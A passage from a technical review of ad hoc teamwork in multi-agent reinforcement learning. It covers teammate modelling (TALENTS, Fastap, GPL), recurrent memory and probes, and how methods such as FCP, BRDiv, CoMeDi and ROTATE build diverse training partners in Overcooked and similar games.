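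*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found the same pattern. TALENTS averaged 431 overall, against 323 for GAMMA and 195 for the plain best-response agent, but in Forced Coordination it scored 28 and the best-response agent scored 70. Both results were statistically significant. The size of TALENTS's advantage is less certain, because the best-response agent averaged only 90 in Ring in this version and between 289 and 640 in the later one.

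Another experiment varied the number of clusters in the Open kitchen. TALENTS scored 866 with 11 clusters, the number with the best silhouette score, but 620 with four and 649 with 16. With only one cluster, the ego agent has nothing to infer, but it still scored 651. The plain best-response agent scored only 427 to 470 in the same kitchen, so the generated partners probably explain a large part of TALENTS's lead over it. Using 11 clusters instead of one adds a similar amount.

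The researchers also compared TALENTS with PACE and with E3T, a self-play method that predicts its partner's intentions. Averaged over the kitchens, TALENTS scored 606, E3T 549 and PACE 313. The researchers think a single game was too short for PACE, which is designed to learn about a partner over several episodes.

### Swapping the partner halfway

To test the forgetting rule, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 2,400-step game with another held-out agent that had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with a version that used plain exponential weights. The plain version didn't update its belief to match the new partner and scored lower than TALENTS in the second half.

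The worked example explains why. After 1,200 steps of consistent evidence for one cluster, plain weights would need about 1,200 steps of equally strong evidence for another, and the game would end first. The comparison is good evidence that an agent needs some way to discount old evidence, but weaker evidence for fixed share in particular, because the alternative did no discounting at all. A fading average, or a recurrent network trained on partner switches, would have been a harder test.

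### What the regret bound guarantees

TALENTS is described as "no-regret", a term from online learning. Regret is the difference between the loss an algorithm accumulates and the loss of some comparison chosen in hindsight. For fixed share, the comparison is the best sequence of clusters with at most m − 1 changes, and the regret over T steps grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{T\Big(m\ln K+m\ln\frac{T}{m}\Big)}$$

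up to a constant factor. This grows more slowly than T when m is fixed, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. From this, the TALENTS researchers conclude that, with a truly novel partner, the ego agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training.

TALENTS does not fully meet the conditions of the bound. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves a version in which every loss lies between 0 and 1 and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of the clusters' losses. TALENTS applies clipping, which may satisfy the first condition, but it does not satisfy the second because it follows only the leading cluster. With two clusters, for example, each mistake by the leader could give the other cluster the lead just before that cluster makes a mistake. The ego agent would then be wrong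 at every step, although one of the clusters would have been wrong no more than half the time.

The settings also have to suit the number of changes. For 2,400 steps, 11 clusters and one change, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound on the regret is about 159 if η and α are chosen optimally, but about 6,200 with TALENTS's settings. The total loss cannot exceed 2,400, so a bound of 6,200 guarantees nothing. TALENTS may still predict well in practice, but this bound cannot be used to explain it.

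Even a perfect bound on prediction loss would not limit how much reward the team loses. Suppose a new cook moves around the kitchen exactly as cluster A would, but on one step in 20 chooses where to leave a dish, and does so as cluster B would. Cluster A predicts 95% of the cook's actions and gets the highest weight. But an ego agent playing the best response to A waits at the wrong counter, and the team delivers nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the ego agent has learned a good response to every cluster, which the Forced Coordination results make doubtful.

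A teammate who reacts to the ego agent causes a further difficulty. For example, a cook might avoid a corridor for the rest of the game after the ego agent blocks it once. Regret compares how well each cluster predicted what the cook then did, but it doesn't account for what the cook would have done if the ego agent had stayed out of the way. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition is inadequate for this reason and propose policy regret, which takes such reactions into account. They prove that no algorithm that sees only the results of its own choices can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the adversary has unlimited memory, but that such a guarantee is possible if the adversary's memory is limited.

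### Fastap and rapid changes

*Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Fastap, which is designed for much more frequent changes. Fastap controls several agents whose other teammates may be replaced every few steps.

Fastap also groups its training teammates into clusters, but it forms them as new teammates are generated. It uses the Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who tend to join tables where many people are already sitting. Before looking at a new group's behaviour, Fastap gives the group these probabilities of joining an existing cluster m or starting a new one:

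$$P(m)=\frac{n_m}{k-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new})=\frac{\alpha}{k-1+\alpha}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of groups already in cluster m, k is the number of groups including the new one, and α now controls how readily new clusters form. If seven groups are split four and three between two clusters and α is 1, the eighth group has a prior probability of 1/2 of joining the larger cluster, 3/8 of joining the smaller one and 1/8 of starting a new one. Fastap multiplies each prior probability by how well the cluster predicts the new group's actions.

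The next step is to train an encoder that settles quickly. During training, a global encoder sees the full state and every agent's actions, and produces a context vector $z_t^m$ for a game with teammates from cluster m. Its main loss is

$$\sum_m \mathbb E\big[\lVert z_t^m-\bar z^m\rVert^2\big]-\log\det R$$

where $\bar z^m$ is the running average of the cluster's context vectors and R is a matrix describing how the averages relate to each other. The first term penalises any step at which the context is far from its cluster's average, so the encoder has to identify the teammates early and then stay consistent. The second keeps the clusters apart. Each controlled agent also has a local encoder, which learns to match the global one from that agent's own observations and actions.

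The idea comes from ESCP, a method for a single agent whose environment changes suddenly. *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (2022) reports that the context vectors from earlier encoders were unstable and lagged behind changes, and that ESCP adapted ten times faster in a grid world.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared the methods in Level-Based Foraging at several rates of change. They used 5 to 8 steps as the standard setting.

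| Steps between changes | Fastap | Fastap without clustering | ODITS | LIAM | ESCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.618 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.562 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.415 | 0.404 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.567 | 0.444 | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.556 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.518 | 0.366 | 0.444 | 0.388 | 0.502 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.484 | 0.222 | 0.416 | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.342 | 0.362 | 0.271 |

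Fastap and ODITS performed almost equally when the teammates stayed the same, but Fastap was far ahead in the standard setting, where teammates change during the task. Removing Fastap's clustering step eliminated most of that advantage. Without it, every group of teammates is its own cluster, so the encoder has to separate groups that behave alike, and its context vector becomes unstable with those teammates. LIAM's context vector lagged behind each change.

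The results at the other rates of change are much weaker evidence because they varied widely between runs. With changes every 2 to 9 steps, ESCP beat Fastap by 0.03, but the standard deviations were about 0.3.

It is also unclear how much Fastap was trained on teammate changes. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues write that teammates stayed fixed during each training episode and changed only in testing, but they also say that changes came every 5 to 8 steps in training. If the teammates were fixed, the loss would reward the encoder for identifying them quickly but not for revising that identification later, so an encoder that identified them in three steps and ignored everything afterwards would satisfy it.

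### When the size of the team changes

Teams can also be open, meaning that they gain or lose members during a task. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, argue that real-world robot teams need to handle changes in size, unknown partners and unfamiliar surroundings together. A single embedding for the whole team is awkward here, because an ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs and the ego agent's best role may depend on who is present.

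*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) introduces graph-based policy learning (GPL), in which a recurrent network computes an embedding for each agent from observed behaviour. A graph neural network, which treats the agents as connected points and can process any number of them, then predicts each teammate's next action.

A second model estimates how much return the ego agent will earn from everyone's actions together. It adds up a value for each agent's action and a value for each pair of actions. The ego agent i doesn't know what its teammates are about to do, so it averages over the predictions:

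$$\bar Q(s,a_i)=Q_i(a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{a_j}q_j(a_j)\,Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)+C(s)$$

Here $q_j(a_j)$ is the predicted probability that teammate j takes action $a_j$, and $Q_{ij}$ is the value of the pair of actions. C(s) collects the terms that don't depend on the ego agent's action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The sum gains a term when a teammate arrives and loses one when a teammate leaves, and the network weights don't have to change.

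In Wolfpack, one of the test games, each hunter earns 4 points if two of them corner a prey together, but a hunter that approaches alone loses 0.5. If a teammate has a 70% chance of joining in, approaching is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.65 points on average. If the chance is only 10%, approaching is worth −0.05, so the ego agent should wait.

Working with pairs also saves computation. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions, but only 360 combinations of two agents' actions. But a sum over pairs can't exactly represent a reward that requires three agents to act at once. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction can lower returns in some environments.

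Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) was trained in teams of up to three agents and tested in teams of up to five. Its two versions averaged scores of 2.3 and 2.4 in foraging, compared with 2.1 for the best alternative. In Wolfpack they averaged 36 and 38, compared with 31. In FortAttack, where a team defends a fort against attackers, they averaged 14 and 17, compared with 8.

Some of the alternatives received the same action predictions as extra inputs. This usually didn't improve their training results, whereas using the predictions to weight the value of each pair did. How the policy uses a teammate model can therefore matter as much as the model's accuracy.

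The test teams were new in size and make-up, but their members came from the same set of types as in training. GPL also assumed that each agent kept its type from arrival to departure and that the ego agent could see everything. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends the approach to partial observability, where the ego agent also needs to model teammates it can't currently see. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for GPL's sum of values by interpreting it as the long-term preferences of the agents in a temporary team, and derives a new algorithm, CIAO, from this theory.

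*Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling* (Sun, Zhang and Cao, 2025) introduces Open-OTAF (Open Online Teammate Adaptation Framework), which does not assume that teammates keep the same type and works under partial observability. It combines ideas from ODITS, Fastap and GPL. Two models infer the current teamwork situation, and the Chinese restaurant process clusters the teammates' policies. A graph attention network then represents a team of any size, distinguishing between kinds of agents and relationships and learning how much weight to give each connection between agents. In Level-Based Foraging, Wolfpack, FortAttack and a navigation game, Open-OTAF outperformed earlier methods and learned faster.

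## The case that memory alone is enough

Some researchers argue that an agent may not need any dedicated teammate model, let alone one as elaborate as Open-OTAF's. They reason that if the ego agent trains with many different teammates, and the best action depends on which one it has, a policy that ignores the difference will earn less reward. Training on reward should therefore teach an agent with a memory to work out what its teammate is like, even if it is never trained to predict the teammate's actions. The agent would also have little reason to remember details that don't affect the reward, whereas LIAM's decoder has to predict them.

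### How a hidden state can serve as an embedding

A recurrent policy carries a vector called the hidden state, $h_t$, from step to step. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common kind of recurrent network, each number in the new state is a mixture of its old value and a proposed replacement:

$$h_t=(1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}+u_t\odot \hat h_t$$

The network computes the proposal $\hat h_t$ and the gate $u_t$ from the current observation and the old state, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. A gate value near 0 keeps the old number, and a value near 1 replaces it with the proposed one.

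Suppose one of these numbers rises whenever a cook delivers a soup quickly and otherwise stays the same. After a few deliveries, it roughly measures the cook's speed. The policy chooses actions from the hidden state, so it can use this number just as LIAM's policy uses its embedding. Training can produce such a number without the designers specifying it, because corrections from the reward pass back through the earlier steps and adjust the weights that compute the gate and the proposal. The hidden state also has to hold everything else the agent remembers, such as where it left a plate.

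*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that recurrent networks trained across many tasks behaved almost indistinguishably from Bayes-optimal agents, and that their internal states changed in roughly the same way. So a network without an explicit belief can approach the behaviour that MeLIBA aims for, at least in tasks simple enough that the optimal policy is known.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that a successful agent's memory must contain some of this information. The paper's agent faces one of several hidden versions of an environment, much as an ego agent faces one of several teammates with fixed policies.

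Suppose two teammates call for different actions in the same situation, and the wrong action costs at least g in return. The ego agent reaches this situation at step t with probability at least ρ, and its total return falls short of the best response by at most ε with either teammate. It can then choose the wrong action with probability at most

$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t} g}$$

The ego agent's action probabilities depend only on its memory and its goal. If its memory were usually the same with both teammates, it would usually act the same way with both and often be wrong with one of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states must therefore be at least $1-\eta_1-\eta_2$, where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the limits for the two teammates. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

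For example, suppose the wrong action loses 10 points, which discounting reduces to 8, and the agent always reaches the situation. If the agent scores within 0.8 points of the best response with each teammate, it can choose the wrong action at most 10% of the time with each. The distance is then at least 0.8, so if the two teammates are equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory could identify the teammate correctly at least 90% of the time.

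The theorem does not require an agent to separate the two teammates if one action works well with both. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result for agents that do well on average across a set of prediction tasks, and notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Neither result shows that training on reward will produce a successful agent. In Ma and colleagues' divided kitchen, for instance, agents trained in the usual way stopped looking for evidence about their teammates.

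### What a linear probe can show

Researchers often use a linear probe to test what a hidden state contains. They freeze the trained agent, record its hidden states over many games, and train a classifier to predict something the agent was never told, such as its teammate's speed. The classifier can use only weighted sums of the hidden state's values. If it is accurate on recordings it did not train on, the hidden state must contain the information in an easily readable form.

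Yamin and colleagues used probes on agents in a small maze with no teammates. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent knows whether its goal is up or down. In some episodes the up and down controls are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying an arm of the fork. When agents first arrived at the fork, the probes identified whether the controls were swapped 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. When agents with memory returned after trying an arm, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for a memoryless agent.

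The agents with memory reached the goal in 75% to 88% of episodes, compared with 19% for the memoryless agent. A memoryless agent that knew the controls in advance always succeeded. But a recurrent agent with the same knowledge succeeded only 78% of the time, so recurrent agents probably fell short partly because they were harder to train, not just because they failed to infer the controls.

Probe results can also mislead, as Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) found in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* They trained three agents together to cover three landmarks, and probed each agent's network for the landmarks the others would choose. In one run, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could score well by always predicting that landmark for that agent. The agents in that run were also bad at adapting. When two unfamiliar partners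 left free only the landmark an agent chose least often, the team covered all three landmarks in 2% or 3% of episodes.

Matiisen and colleagues then shuffled the agents' order in each training episode, which discouraged them from settling on favourite landmarks. The probes still predicted the other agents' landmarks correctly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But even a fair probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers have to look at the agent's behaviour to find out whether the policy uses it.

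### Partners who work at different speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked at both hidden states and behaviour. They trained a GRU agent in five small Overcooked kitchens, where the two subtasks are preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner has a waiting time for each subtask, the number of steps between its actions. The waiting times came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing.

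The ego agent has an extra action that sets which subtask its partner works on. It has to learn the partner's speeds from the interaction. It receives rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, also for steps such as putting onions in the pot. The ego agent's own waiting time is always 2. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a faster ego agent learned to ignore its partner, while a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy.

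They compared this agent with three others: a recurrent agent trained with a single partner, an agent without memory, and a recurrent agent trained with varied partners but unable to choose its partners' subtasks. With unfamiliar partners, the full agent earned more reward than either the single-partner agent or the memoryless one. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at. This is good evidence that the agent used what it had learned about its partner.

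The probes predicted the partner's speed at each subtask from the hidden state, averaged from the start of the episode. At the first step, they did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy increased over the episode and was highest for the full agent. However, the probes were trained and tested on different episodes with the same 46 partners, so the results do not show that a probe could predict the speeds of a partner that was not in its training data.

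In another experiment, the partner changed at a random point in half the training episodes. Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested the ego agent in three kitchens with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and replaced it with the opposite kind of partner after 300 of 600 steps. Although the agent's memory was not reset, the rate of soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner mostly to serving. Its hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner.

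The last experiment removed the ego agent's view of its partner and of the rest of the kitchen. It received only its own position, its orientation and the object it was holding. The partners all prepared ingredients but differed in how often they acted at random. With six new partners, the agents delivered these average numbers of soups per episode:

| Agent without sight of its partner | Soups per episode |
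|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

The memoryless agent's low score is weak evidence about partner modelling, because an agent that can't see the kitchen also needs memory to keep track of the pot and its own work. The comparison with the single-partner agent is more useful, since both had memory. But training with unreliable partners may simply have taught the ego agent to do more of the work itself, regardless of its partner. The test partners were also extreme, with three acting at random at most 10% of the time and three at least 90%, so a rough distinction between good and bad partners would have been enough.

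### When training gives no reason to model the partner

The probes were much less accurate for the agent that could not choose its partner's subtask. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent develops information about its partner when it can influence what the partner does. This fits Yamin and colleagues' theorem. An agent that assigns subtasks should have a fast server serve and a fast preparer prepare ingredients, so it needs to distinguish the two. Without that control, the same routine may work well with both, and the agent loses little by treating them alike.

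The gap may have other causes. The partner of the agent without influence changed subtask halfway through the episode, so before then the agent had no direct evidence of the partner's speed at the second subtask. The probes were also less accurate for this agent than for the one trained with a single partner, even though that agent had never needed to tell partners apart. Some of the information the probes found may therefore have been a by-product of processing different observations. A fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen, and even an untrained recurrent network might retain some information about that. Probes of an untrained network would have been a better baseline than probes of random numbers.

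*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that recurrent agents may not use their memory if training doesn't require it. In the paper's game, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the others will do, and the team earns reward for correct predictions. Recurrent agents trained together scored 9.97, but agents that received no observations still scored about 9. The agents had learned simple conventions that made everyone predictable. Replacing two of the recurrent agents with fixed-policy partners lowered the score to 4.80.

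New agents then trained with two partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point. The recurrent agents learned to predict these partners, while memoryless agents did worse and agents without observations failed. The case for memory therefore depends on training with partners who behave differently enough that remembering them helps.

### How far the kitchen result reaches

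The partners in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments differed in speed but shared the same two underlying policies, one for each subtask. A GRU can estimate speed by counting the steps between actions, and the best assignment is often to give the partner the subtask it does faster. A convention, such as the meaning of a colour hint in Hanabi, can be much harder to infer than speed, and the ego agent must also have learned how to respond to it.

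The ego agent also had unusually direct influence over its partner. It could assign a subtask at any step, and the partner would switch to it. A person might refuse or already have started something else. In ordinary Overcooked, an agent can influence its partner only indirectly, for instance by leaving onions within reach. It is unclear whether this weaker influence would be enough for a useful partner representation to develop.

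The test partners were only partly unfamiliar. The training and test speeds share the values 2 and 3, so four of the 25 possible test combinations could have come up in training. Only nine combinations use new values for both subtasks, and each new value is close to a training value (0 is next to 1, 8 is between 7 and 9, and 10 is just above 9). The test shows that the agent can adapt to new combinations of speeds within or just outside the training range.

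Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained each agent five times in each kitchen and tested only the most successful run, so their results show what a recurrent agent can learn but not how reliably.

These experiments did not include an agent with a dedicated teammate model, so they can't show whether one would have helped. LIAM's baseline without a teammate model also had a memory, but it earned lower returns than LIAM. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) later tested LIAM-style action prediction in a foraging game where teammates wanted different fruits and gave a noisy signal of their goals. Prediction raised the average return by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy and 142.6% when there was no signal. But the version without prediction appears to have chosen its goals from the current observation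 alone. Adding the prediction network also gave the agent a memory, which may account for some or all of the gain.

### Adapting to strategies in a self-interested game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested recurrent agents with co-players that differed in strategy instead of speed. The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1.

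The best response depends on the co-player's strategy. Against someone who always cooperates, defecting every time earns 200 points and cooperating earns 100. Against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, defecting every time earns only 2 points, while cooperating still earns 100. The training co-players covered a wide range of such strategies because each had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

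Weis and colleagues found that agents trained with these co-players learned to identify a co-player's strategy and move towards the best response within a single episode, with their weights fixed. One version of the agent learned from reward alone. Another also learned to predict future observations, which included the co-player's moves, so it was closer to explicit modelling. Both versions adapted, but only the first is evidence that reward and memory are enough. Both learned by playing, whereas *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) examines sequence models trained offline on learning histories.

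These agents were self-interested, so a best response meant earning more for themselves, even at the co-player's expense. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained another against it, the new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted. In the version trained on reward alone, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation, while the payoffs limited its co-player to an average of at most 0.5. With a shared reward, an agent has no reason to extort its teammate, because it can't gain from the teammate's loss.

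Among self-interested agents, knowing the co-player's identity can also prevent cooperation. Agents that trained half the time with each other and half the time with the random strategies learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if they were told in advance which co-player they faced. Weis and colleagues argue that having to infer a co-player's strategy makes agents vulnerable to extortion, and that their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation. This result does not justify withholding information about teammates in ad hoc teamwork, because when the reward is shared and the teammate's policy is fixed, the ego agent can always ignore accurate information, so having it cannot lower the best achievable return.

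## The case that the training pool sets the limit

Memory and dedicated teammate models both learn from the teammates in the training pool, so some researchers conclude that the choice of training partners matters more than the ego agent's design. Strouse, McKee and colleagues argue in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that the central problem is producing a diverse set of partners.

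If every cook in the training pool carries onions around the counter, the ego agent can fail to adapt in two ways when it meets a cook who passes them across it. The encoder has never processed a history like this one, so its training doesn't determine which embedding it should produce. Even if the embedding is informative, the policy has never been rewarded for picking up onions from the counter. An agent that relies on memory has the same problem, because training with the pool also shaped its hidden state.

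Neural networks can often handle cases that lie between their training examples, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found with new combinations of speeds. Those who think the training pool sets the limit argue that networks are unreliable further from those examples, so designers who want an agent to work with more kinds of teammates should build a better pool.

### Different seeds and saved checkpoints

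Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) builds a pool without measuring how varied it is. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed, and saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the earlier checkpoints stand in for less skilled partners. The ego agent then learns to maximize its average return across all 96 policies. Because these policies have fixed weights, the ego agent has to adapt to them.

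Strouse and colleagues trained every ego agent with the same learning algorithm and recurrent network, and changed only its training partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five Overcooked kitchens, with three kinds of held-out partner.

| Held-out partner | FCP | FCP without earlier checkpoints | FCP with varied partner networks | Varied partner networks without earlier checkpoints |
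|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied design and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When the earlier checkpoints were removed from the FCP training pool, deliveries with an agent that imitated human players fell by more than half, even though the ego agent still had a memory and 32 training partners. Deliveries with untrained agents also fell, which is less surprising because untrained agents made up a third of the full pool. Varying the training partners' network architecture helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing.

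FCP relies on random seeds to produce different conventions, and they may not, as the Rainbow agents in Hanabi showed.

### Teammates that need different responses

Designers can reward the policies in a pool for behaving differently, but this can produce differences that don't matter. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that cooks who differ only in the routes they walk can swap partners without losing any reward.

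Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), the method that Rahman and colleagues developed to avoid such superficial differences, looks for teammates that require different best responses. It trains K teammates, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_K$, each with an intended partner, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_K$, to maximise

$$\sum_i J(\pi_i,\mu_i)+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}\Big[\big(J(\pi_i,\mu_i)-J(\pi_j,\mu_i)\big)+\big(J(\pi_i,\mu_i)-J(\pi_i,\mu_j)\big)\Big]$$

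Here J is the expected team return, as before. The objective rewards high self-play returns, which teammates earn with their intended partners, and low cross-play returns, which they earn with another teammate's intended partner. The coefficient α weights the gap between self-play and cross-play returns.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines more exactly what a pool should cover. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible teammate. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some teammate without a best response. An ego agent can respond optimally to any teammate if it can play every policy in this set and can identify when to use each one. For each policy in the set, the pool therefore needs at least one teammate to which that policy is a best response.

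Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose A, B or C. The table shows the team's payoff.

| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B | Teammate plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The minimum coverage set has three policies: always A, always B and always C. An ego agent that has learned only A and B earns 4 with a teammate who always plays C, when it could earn 6. A more accurate embedding of the teammate would not help, because both responses the agent knows earn 4.

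BRDiv does not find all three policies in this game. A pool with one teammate for each action scores 22 + 56α on BRDiv's objective. When α is positive, replacing the C player with a second B player raises the score to 22 + 64α. The complete pool scores lower because the C player works moderately well with the partners of both other teammates.

Rahman, Cui and Stone's method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed penalty with constraints. It maximises the self-play returns, subject to

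$$J(\pi_i,\mu_i)\ge J(\pi_j,\mu_i)+\tau \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_i,\mu_i)\ge J(\pi_i,\mu_j)+\tau$$

for every pair of different i and j. Each teammate must do better with its intended partner than with anyone else's, by at least a small margin τ, and each partner must do best with its intended teammate. With τ = 1, the complete pool meets every constraint, since the C player earns 6 with its own partner and 4 with the others. A pool with two B players fails, because their partners are interchangeable. L-BRDiv gives each constraint its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policies violate the constraint and falls once they satisfy it.

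L-BRDiv consistently found all three policies in this game, while BRDiv and a similar method called LIPO found two. In a second game, agents scored by reaching the corners of a grid, with different payoffs for different pairs of corners. Only L-BRDiv found all four policies in the minimum coverage set. In a small version of Level-Based Foraging, the set had six policies, one for each order of collecting three items. L-BRDiv found five of them in three of the four training runs and four in the other run, more than the other methods found.

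Rahman, Cui and Stone then trained a recurrent ego agent with each pool and tested it with hand-written teammates: six in the payoff game, 15 in the corner game and eight in foraging. Agents trained with L-BRDiv's pools earned significantly higher returns in all three environments, though the paper shows these returns only as learning curves, without exact final scores. In a simpler corner game, where agents earned a point only if they reached the same corner, all three methods found the full coverage set and BRDiv was slightly ahead.

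These results support the idea that an ego agent lacks the skills to work with kinds of teammates missing from its training pool. But the tests suited L-BRDiv. Six of the eight foraging teammates each followed one of the six collection orders that make up the coverage set, so the test measured coverage of a list the experimenters already had in mind.

### Why some generated teammates sabotage the task

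BRDiv, LIPO and similar adversarial diversity methods reward a teammate for failing with other teammates' partners, so they can produce teammates that fail on purpose. Suppose two cooks in a cooking game each score 100 points with their own partner and 95 with the other's. One cook can widen this gap by first putting a plate in an odd place, then ruining the rest of the game if the plate stays there. The cook's own partner has learned to pick it up, but other partners leave it. This might lower the score with the cook's own partner to 98, but it lowers the score with everyone else to zero. The gap grows from 5 to 98, even though the two cooks may still have the same underlying strategy.

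Sarkar and colleagues call the opening signal a handshake. An ego agent is unlikely to find the right response by chance during training. Without that response, it gets almost no reward whatever else it does, so it learns little about cooperation from such a teammate.

Their method, CoMeDi (Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity), adds one convention at a time. The new teammate $\mu_n$ and its partner $\pi_n$ train to increase

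$$J(\pi_n,\mu_n)-\max_{i<n}J(\pi_i,\mu_n)$$

This is the gap between the teammate's return with its own partner and its return with the most compatible earlier partner. Sarkar and colleagues derive it from a score for the whole pool, which measures the best return any convention in the pool can earn with each test convention. Adding the new convention raises this score by at least the gap multiplied by the probability of meeting that convention.

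CoMeDi uses a method called mixed play to discourage handshakes. At the start of a game, the actions come from a mixture of the teammate's own partner and another partner. At a random moment, without any signal, the game switches to the teammate's own partner and the normal reward. A cook that sees the plate still lying there may therefore be about to play with its own partner, in which case sabotage would lower its reward.

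Researchers disagree about whether to remove saboteurs from the training pool. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue that designers should not rule them out, because real teammates may behave that way. But most definitions of ad hoc teamwork assume that teammates share a goal, and an ego agent gains little from training with partners it is unlikely to meet and can barely learn from.

### Teammates that expose the ego agent's weaknesses

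FCP, BRDiv and CoMeDi finish the pool before the ego agent starts training, so they cannot take account of what the agent finds difficult. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate teammates in response to the agent's current weaknesses. Their measure of weakness is cooperative regret, the return that the ego agent loses by not playing the best response:

$$R(\pi,\mu)=J(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)-J(\pi,\mu)$$

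Here BR(μ) is the best response to teammate μ. Regret is the difference between two quantities, and normalised return is their ratio. ROTATE alternates between two steps. It first freezes the ego agent and trains a new teammate with which the agent has high regret. It then adds that teammate to the pool and trains the ego agent with teammates drawn at random from the whole pool.

Training teammates only to maximise regret can also produce bad teammates. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a teammate chooses X or Y. X earns the team 5 points whatever the ego agent does, so regret is always zero. Y earns 1 point if the ego agent chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An ego agent that chooses A 60% of the time has a regret of 0.4 with Y, so a teammate trained to maximise regret chooses Y, even though Y is worse for the team.

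ROTATE therefore also rewards a teammate for how well it and its best response perform together. If this reward and regret have equal weight, X scores 5 in the example and Y scores 1.4, so the teammate chooses X.

A teammate could still behave well with its best response and badly in situations that only the ego agent gets into. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best response keeps its distance, so the robot looks competent, but once it has stopped in a narrow kitchen nobody can finish a dish. ROTATE guards against this by measuring regret and competence from situations throughout the game:

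$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\text{ego}}}\big[R(s)+\lambda_1V^{*}(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\text{BR}}}\big[R(s)+\lambda_2V^{*}(s)\big]$$

The teammate reaches the states in $p_{\text{ego}}$ with the ego agent and those in $p_{\text{BR}}$ with its best response. R(s) is the regret from state s onwards, V*(s) is the return that the best response can earn from there, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight competence. A teammate that makes success impossible lowers V*(s), so sabotage no longer benefits the teammate once these weights are high enough.

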